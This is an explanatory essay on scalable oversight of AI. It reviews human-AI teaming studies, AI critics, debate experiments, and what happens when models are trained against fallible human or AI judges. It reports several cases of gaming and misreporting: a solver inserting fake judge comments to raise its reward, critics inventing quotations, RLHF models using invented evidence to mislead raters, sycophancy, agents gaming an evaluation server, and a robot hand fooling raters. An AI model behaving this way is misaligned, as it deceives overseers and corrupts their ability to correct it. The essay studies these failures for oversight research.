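*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarize it, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, but better on tasks that involved creating something. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall difference.

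The comparison is demanding. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 improved by 16 percentage points, but they and the model would still count as a failed combination because the model alone did slightly better. Someone who only wants the right answer can use the AI system alone. That doesn't help with oversight, because its purpose is to find out when the system is wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when people were more accurate than the AI system, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI system was more accurate, adding a person usually made the results worse. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for cases where the AI system outperforms people.

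A more promising kind of help is a written critique, in which an AI system points out possible flaws for a person to check. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Another OpenAI team applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

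Critiques probably work well for code because they turn a vague task into a precise one. A reviewer who reads that a program will crash on an empty list can test it on one. GPT-4's research suggestions were much harder to follow up, since a question such as whether a Lojban phrase has other idiomatic meanings could take hours to settle. Critics can also miss errors. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), which Recchia and colleagues cite, language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem themselves. Models have become much better at programming, so that result may be out of date.

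### Knowledge, attention and deference

People may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it, because they are not looking closely, or because they trust the AI system's answer. These causes need different remedies, but most of the experiments do not separate them.

People miss more errors when they lack knowledge of the subject. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so programming knowledge, rather than familiarity with the tool, seems to help.

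But the same people fixed 51% of the defects in the second round of the study, up from 28% in the first, after seeing how their earlier programs did on fuller tests. They can't have learned much Python in between. They were no more likely to check, but their checks were better aimed, and they more often understood what the output meant. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, but it suggests that many first-round failures were lapses of attention.

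Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous program had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the failed program and the one with the silent defect. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar problem in everyday use called approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve.

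Closer attention is not always enough to catch an AI's errors. In the main Recchia experiment, people had 20 minutes for each question, and a later group also received $15 for nearly every right answer. They still did no better than GPT-4. Either the questions were too hard for them or they trusted GPT-4's answers too much, and the experiment can't show which.

Deference is easier to defend than inattention because it is often sensible. Someone who is right 55% of the time and has an adviser who is right 75% of the time should usually follow the adviser. But an overseer who does this contributes nothing. If reviewers approved an AI system's work because they trust the system, a developer's report of their approval adds no evidence beyond whatever made them trust it. One way to limit deference is to have overseers commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Overseers in the Recchia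 experiments did this for every question but still moved towards wrong answers afterwards, perhaps because most began with little more than a guess.

A deflationary account does not specifically predict deference or failures caused by missing knowledge. Missing knowledge limits flawless reasoners too, and they would often defer to a better-informed adviser.

If people mostly respond to familiar patterns, as the recognition claim holds, they will look hard at work when something seems out of place and otherwise accept it, feeling as sure as if they had checked it. The Python study fits this prediction fairly well. Participants readily dealt with programs that visibly failed, but when defects were silent, they were confident whether or not they had found them. On this view, telling people to concentrate will help only a little, because work that looks normal gives them no cue about where to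 concentrate.

Yet in 40 of the 71 silent-defect cases, participants tested a specific requirement even though every automatic check had passed. One noticed that the provided example never mixed upper- and lower-case letters, wrote a test that did, and watched the program fail. Noticing a missing test is hard to explain as recognizing a familiar pattern, unless "pattern" covers almost anything. The simple rule "accept the program if it passes the checks" is no better an explanation, since it matches what people did in only 43 of the 71 cases. Those who fixed a defect also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and spent more of that time away from the keyboard. Fixing the defect accounts for some of the extra minutes, but the pauses are what one would expect if people were reading and thinking.

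If Recchia and colleagues observed confirmation bias, it is harder to explain under the radical claim that people improvise their opinions. Someone who formed a new opinion at every step would have no earlier belief to protect while researching. A defender of the claim could reply that GPT-4's answer was still on the page, and that people formed the same opinion from it each time they looked.

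## Does hearing AI systems debate correct the judge's errors?

In the Python study, most people who missed a silent defect never tested the faulty requirement. A critic who named that requirement would have helped them, but a critic can be mistaken or dishonest too. Debate tries to deal with this by setting two AI systems against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a simple version, which works roughly as follows:

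1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making statements, in which each can support its own answer and attack the other's.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing."
4. If developers are using debate for training, the verdict becomes the reward, so each system learns to do whatever wins.

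In debate experiments, researchers usually assign one AI system the right answer and the other a wrong one, then count how often the judge chooses correctly. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues unopposed for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary oversight, since a person who rates an AI system's work normally hears only that system's side.

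Debate rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, a system that falsely calls a program reliable has to defend that claim against every possible input, while its opponent needs only one input that crashes the program. If the assumption holds, lying is a losing strategy, and both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The 2018 paper acknowledges that whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

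Debate seems well suited to the judges that deflationary accounts describe. If people are good at recognizing things but poor at searching for them, it makes sense to let an AI system search for flaws, so that the judge only has to recognize a flaw once the system points it out. But a judge who has learned what a good rebuttal sounds like may reward anything that sounds like one, just as a code reviewer may reward tidiness.

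### Hidden texts

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer to questions about a long text. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better when they saw the arguments. The same group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still performed about equally well whether or not they saw the arguments.

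Later results were better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges did better with human debaters than with a human consultant. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges too. In both studies the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that some of the gain came from this access. A debater who quotes the decisive passage gives the judge useful evidence, but the judge's success then doesn't show that the judge can follow a difficult argument.

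In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which no text was hidden from the AI judges, and got mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate in such settings did not significantly beat asking the weak judge for an answer without a debate.

### Debating obscure facts

The largest of the recent experiments with human judges gave the debaters no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers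 balanced each condition so that about half the judges started with the false belief.

Judges then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, about American policy in the 1970s, the truthful debater said the government had banned civil supersonic flights over the country, which kept Concorde off lucrative routes. Its opponent replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who dimly remembers Concorde can see the mistake in that reply, even if they would never have thought of Concorde themselves.

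Among the 92 people who judged a debate in this way, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. Among the 80 people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points after debate.

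The gain of 16 percentage points probably overstates the effect, because this group happened to start low. Every other group began at 50% to 52%. Two of those groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all three groups, which had 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, an imbalance that would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. The improvement therefore looks real, but ten points is a better estimate of its size.

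An accuracy of 57.6% is also modest, since tossing a coin would give 50%. Developers who rewarded the winners of these debates would reward the false side more than four times in ten. The judges' starting beliefs partly explain this, because a group with fewer false beliefs would have scored higher. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them, and some of the false ones are partly true. In the supersonic example, the false statement was that the US government had funded research and then given up on it. The government did fund a supersonic airliner, until Congress canceled it in 1971.

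Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question, but in a sample this small that is not reliably better than chance. If the result held up, it would count against the claim that people improvise their opinions, because these judges would have changed a general belief and applied it to a new question.

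### Judges who start with a false belief

People who oversee AI will sometimes bring mistaken beliefs to the task, so it matters whether debate helps them in particular. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with skeptical ones. Each judge assessed several claims and could question the AI systems, which had scientific sources to cite.

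| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 62% | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| False general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 20% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| Mainstream on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Skeptical on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Overall, debate raised the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' judges from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Skeptics improved under both methods. Debate's advantage over consultancy for skeptics was 4.7 points, which Rahman and colleagues report as not significant in the main text but as significant in a figure caption. The study is a weaker test of false beliefs than it sounds, because the skeptics' initial accuracy on the specific claims was almost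 as high as the other judges'.

In consultancy, judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood. So the truth had an advantage even when nobody was there to refute the lie. But the advantage was too small to make the judges a useful check, since they abandoned about half of their correct answers when a consultant argued against those answers.

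Carro and colleagues provide the harder test because their false believers started far below chance. These judges improved the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and the change within this group was not significant by itself. Across all three groups who judged the statements they had read about, the false believers' accuracy rose from 28% to 44%.

That is a considerable improvement, yet it leaves them worse than a coin toss, so a majority vote among them would do worse still.

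### Voting and talking it over

Voting works better in a group with mixed beliefs. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, whose members had read about the same statements. They then calculated how each group would have voted. Majority voting was right for 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the human experiments.

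These gains of nearly 20 points are larger than the gain for individuals mainly because voting exaggerates the members' tendency to be right or wrong. Before the debate, individuals were right slightly less than half the time, so voting lowered accuracy. Afterwards they were right about 59% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority verdict about 63% of the time, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. The extra benefit from weighting votes by confidence is a difference of two groups out of 72. Groups in which most members held the false general belief still did worse than chance, at 44% with weighted votes.

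Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. People who discussed a debate with two AI systems improved by less than three points, which could easily be chance, and also became more confident. Developers who want to combine several people's judgments would do better to collect their votes separately than to have them discuss the debate as a group.

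### When the style of an argument changes the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether judges respond to the style of an argument as well as its content. They built debates from four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants each read one debate without seeing the original story, chose the suspect they thought guilty and received a small bonus if they were right.

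In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive style that its opponent did not. The four styles were returning repeatedly to an early point, arguing at length, using technical-sounding language and using faulty logic. The debaters always took their facts from the story, and the truthful side used a persuasive style as often as the untruthful side did.

On average, using one of these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, because only about 75 people saw each style. The experiment is therefore evidence that style affects verdicts, but it doesn't show which styles do.

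Liu and colleagues also tested each debate on six language models and rewrote it unless at least one model moved towards the side using the style and none moved away. So the 8.6 points measure the effect of manipulations selected because they worked on AI judges, and ordinary ones might have less effect. In unaltered debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Puzzlingly, they chose the first speaker slightly less often, 67% of the time, when that speaker used one of the styles, so nearly all of the effect came from the second speaker's use of them. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, which makes this comparison imprecise.

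Fewer than a third of the people who saw a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the style. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the rest), but they were no better at finding the culprit. The side using the style was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting it would prevent some mistakes and cause others.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories may instead have differed in difficulty. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same stories with the order reversed.

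### What the two experiments show together

The two experiments measured different things, although the papers' titles sound contradictory. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, so they could show that debate helped. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a verdict beforehand and had no group without a debate. Their judges were right about 52% of the time overall, which is close to guessing, but we can't tell from that whether the debates had made them better or worse.

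In Carro and colleagues' debates, the truthful side won about 59% of the time, 9 points better than even. A persuasive style gave about the same advantage in Liu and colleagues' debates. If both figures applied to a single debate, a liar with a persuasive style would do about as well as a plain-spoken, truthful opponent. Nobody has run that experiment, and the truthful side could adopt the same style. But the incentive for honesty in these debates seems no stronger than the incentive for style, so training a system on the verdicts would reward both.

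The judges also differed in what they already knew. A judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment might remember Concorde, or know that a claim about black holes was wrong, while Liu and colleagues' judges knew only what the debaters chose to tell them about the crime. Those who cited physical evidence in their explanations found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but most of those who cited it had read one of the two easier stories.

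Judges' confidence was a sign of accuracy in one experiment but not in the other. Carro and colleagues' judges were right about 74% of the time when their confidence after the debate was at least 75 out of 100, while Liu and colleagues' most confident judges were right less than half the time. One explanation is that debate helps when it gives judges something they can recognize or verify, because otherwise they can only compare how good the arguments sound. This explanation fits the results of the hidden-text experiments.

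### AI judges

Developers need far more verdicts than people could give, so in practice AI systems would do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues showed the same kinds of debate to eight language models and, in most settings, found no gain comparable to that seen in people. With no belief imposed on it, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Several of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could do little except introduce errors.

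In other trials, the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, whereas people with false beliefs had improved. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model playing a role may treat staying in character as part of its instructions.

Panels of AI judges had trouble with shared errors as well. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Using seven judges instead of three did not reliably help. Discussion did help panels of seven that combined different models and personas, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%.

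Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such uneven results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings they tested of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it also matters whether human judges check objections or defer to them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

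In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have AI systems work together to find the exact point on which they disagree, instead of competing to win. Either system may change its position. AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method assumes that the systems are basically honest, while debate is supposed to work even when one of them isn't.

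### Training with debate

The debaters did not change during any of these experiments, but debate is ultimately meant as a way of training AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model to write solutions and used a weaker, fixed model to judge whether the final answers were right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes, *r*, that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model that wrote the solutions also learned to act as a critic, with a reward of 1 − *r*.

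Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It began inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. The small difference in peak accuracy matters less than the fact that, with a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

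In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solver restored accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, although the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations.

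No person judged any of these debates, and mathematics has definite answers that many oversight tasks lack. Another result suggests the judge may limit what debate can achieve even when the critic is competent and has every reason to be honest. Kenton and colleagues trained the model on the correct answers to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this accurately. When they then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

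## What happens when AI is trained to please a judge who makes mistakes?

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the solver that had no critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge because they raised its score. This kind of training searches for whatever the judge rewards, so it will probably find any pattern in the judge's mistakes. That pattern can therefore matter more than the number of mistakes.

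### Two judges with the same error rate

Suppose five judges vote on an answer and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If all five judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one judge alone. A developer could not tell the two panels apart by checking any one judge's record, because each judge is right 80% of the time in both.

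Selecting the best-rated output makes shared mistakes much more harmful. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong but contain something, such as an invented statistic, that makes the judge rate them above every correct output. Someone who takes one output at random gets a bad one 5% of the time. A developer who generates 50 outputs and keeps the best-rated one gets a bad one whenever the batch contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With 10 outputs the chance is 40%, and with 100 it is over 99%. As the developer generates more outputs, the ratings keep improving while the chosen output becomes more likely to be wrong.

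A judge who gives the top rating to a random 5% of outputs misrates about as many outputs as the other judge. But the best-rated of 50 outputs will be wrong at most about 5% of the time, because an output that gets the top rating by chance is usually correct.

RLHF doesn't pick the best of 50 outputs, but it has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user already believes at the expense of the truth. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result, the direction of change depends on the covariance between affirming the user and earning reward, measured on the model's outputs before training. If a share *p* of those outputs affirm the user, the initial change is proportional to:

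*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward when affirming − average reward otherwise)

Sycophancy grows if affirming answers get higher rewards on average, even when raters prefer the blunt truth in many individual cases. The reward model doesn't correct this because, like Goldberg's models of the psychologists, it smooths out the raters' inconsistency but keeps the mistakes they share.

### Models that became more convincing

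Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with real people as judges. They used two models that are small and dated by today's standards, one for reading comprehension and one for programming, and compared how well people judged each model's work before and after training.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's answer and its argument. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. In a pilot study, students had written only two or three simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's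 ratings of arguments about similar passages and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies.

| | Reading, specialized reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs people approved | 6 points | 9 points | 14 points |
| Share of all judgments that were mistaken, before and after training | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
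| Share of wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The students who judged the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase either.

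Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it stuck to one answer and supported it with invented evidence that people found more believable. The untrained model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test a student wrote, but some of the trained model's incorrect programs passed all of the student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the student even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% and didn't fool the student.

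The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. The training score came entirely from tests, so nothing rewarded the tidy code that might fool a rater who can't run it. Which weakness a model exploits will depend on what the developer rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model scored each answer without seeing the passage. The model in training saw only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Under these conditions, the model can only learn to make its answers sound right.

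Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with the full passage available to both models. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. They did not rerun the human study or test the other two settings. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the new instructions must also have made a difference.

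In a reply that appears with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately didn't give the reward model the passage, because real judges often have no time to check a long article. They add that they never rewarded deception as such. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a model of raters who can't check the source. But their freelancers had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was standing in for.

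The reading results therefore show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, and they are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is stronger, because passing two tests is real evidence that a program works, but it has milder flaws of the same kind, since the training setup cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

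### Does a model learn the raters' mistakes as its goal?

Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors," so a system that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn those errors as part of its goal. He thinks a sufficiently powerful system that perfectly maximized this goal would kill the people who rated it.

Paul Christiano gave an example of this mechanism in 2015. Suppose people label videos by what they show, and one video contains only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple." A system that has learned what apples look like will say it isn't an apple, but one that has learned to predict the labelers might say it is, because some labelers would take the money. The two systems agree on ordinary fruit, so ordinary testing won't distinguish them. Something similar happened in 2017, when researchers training a simulated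 robot hand to grasp a ball found that it had learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it.

Defenders of RLHF reply that the robot hand learned everything from the ratings, whereas RLHF only adjusts a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) varied this penalty for a model that wrote summaries. As they relaxed it, the reward model's scores for the summaries kept rising, but people's preference for them rose at first and then fell. This suggests that moderate training on imperfect ratings can do more good than harm. However, a model that has learned from so much human writing should also be better at predicting human mistakes. Theory alone probably can't settle which effect is stronger.

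Optimists also point to evidence that neural networks can learn from mostly random labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. The best network was still right more than 90% of the time. If networks can tolerate that much noise, biased human ratings might reduce accuracy only slightly.

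The network can still learn because the right label remains the most common, and with enough data it can detect the difference. There are ten digits, so about ten of every 100 random labels will be right by luck. Adding the one correct label, an image of a seven gets the label "7" about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times. Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favored particular wrong digits, and the network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for noise in which every wrong label is equally likely. With *K* categories and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as less than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels are wrong, which is 90% for ten digits.

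All of this evidence concerns random error. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else about the image. Suppose every labeler reads a seven with a bar through it as a four. If one seven in twenty has a bar, only 5% of the labels for sevens are wrong, far less noise than the networks tolerated in the experiments. But a network trained on these labels will learn to classify barred sevens as fours, and more data labeled the same way will only reinforce the mistake. Rolnick and colleagues also tested their networks on ordinary images, whereas reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well, including those that score higher than they should. They say that they assume chance errors, not an adversary.

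### Students that outperform their teachers

Better evidence for the optimists comes from an experiment in which the mistakes were not random. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong OpenAI models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong model might simply have copied the weak one's mistakes. They measured how far it did better than that by the performance gap recovered:

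(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

In one of their image experiments, for example, the weak teacher was right 56.6% of the time, and the strong model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels. When trained on the teacher's labels, the strong model reached 64.2%, closing 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or about 42%.

Strong models nearly always outperformed their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, they recovered at least a fifth of the gap, and the largest models often recovered more than half. An extra training term that reinforced the strong model's own confident answers raised the figure to nearly 80% for the widest gap. The hopeful interpretation is that the strong model could already do the task, and the weak labels only had to indicate which task was wanted.

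However, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues also did not test what happens when another model is trained against the resulting reward model, which is when training reinforces replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number constant. When the wrong labels were random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the student could easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes, it did little better than the teacher. In an extreme test, they wrote the teacher's verdict into every question, so the student could simply copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing, and to only about 5% with the extra training term.

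The human case could resemble that extreme test more than the main experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be especially easy for language models to imitate because the models learn from human writing. More reassuringly, they also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

Later work has improved the methods and clarified when they fail. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations for the students' success, including that training stops before they fully absorb the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen signs of this in some students, whose accuracy rose and then fell during training, but finding the best time to stop required the correct answers. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*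 (2025) examines consistently biased labels, such as medical labels skewed towards certain groups of patients, and proposes a remedy for the failures they cause. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are right, and reports results close to those from training on correct labels. Such a filter still needs some information about which labels are right.

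In Anthropic's recent *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. The agents could do this because an evaluation server scored each attempt, but people supervising a superhuman system would not have such scores. The agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, so the research itself relied on a judge that could be exploited. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

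So the optimists are right that a model doesn't have to inherit all of its teacher's mistakes. But their evidence is weakest for predictable mistakes, which are the ones Yudkowsky worries about.

### Debate when the judge has unknown blind spots

If training can't be relied on to ignore systematic errors, the oversight method has to allow for them. Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a way for debate to do this in 2025. They assume only that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. One AI debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. The debate then has an extra rule:

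1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to reject the human's answers.
2. The set can include at most a fraction *ε* of the questions drawn from some agreed distribution, *μ*.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.
4. Alice has to win in spite of these replacements.

Suppose Alice claims that a program is safe and her whole case depends on one human judgment. If Bob may reverse a limited fraction of the judge's answers, he can reverse that one and win. Alice can still win if she has several independent arguments and Bob can't reverse enough answers to spoil them all. Hilton and Irving show that, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors in any *ε*-fraction of the answers. Nobody has to find the judge's blind spots, because Bob can act as if they were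 in the worst possible places.

They are less sure what happens with debaters of limited ability. Bob's set could also be far too large to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to reject each question as it comes up. The copy is reset after each question, and testing it on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many.

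The unsolved part is the choice of *μ*. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally face, or of those that trained debaters put to the judge. If the allowance is based on ordinary questions and the debaters steer disputes into a rare blind spot, Bob could overrule every answer in the debate, leaving Alice unable to prove even true claims. If the allowance is a share of the debaters' own questions, it may be much too small, because the judge could be wrong about most of them. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people are wrong on no more than *ε* of them.

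An objection in the comments on the proposal illustrates the first of these problems. In it, the judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could apparently reverse every one of them. Alice would then win only if she could prove her claim without the judge.

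A commenter also asked how any experiment could establish *ε* when many of the questions put to the judge have no known answers. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with the judge's would give some idea of the error rate. He also suggested raising *ε* until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing."

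The comparison with a better team would reveal mistakes that come from haste or ignorance. It would miss any mistake that the experts share with the judge, so it can show that *ε* is too low but not that it is high enough. Irving's fallback sets *ε* according to the resources developers have, and the true error rate could be higher.

### Juries

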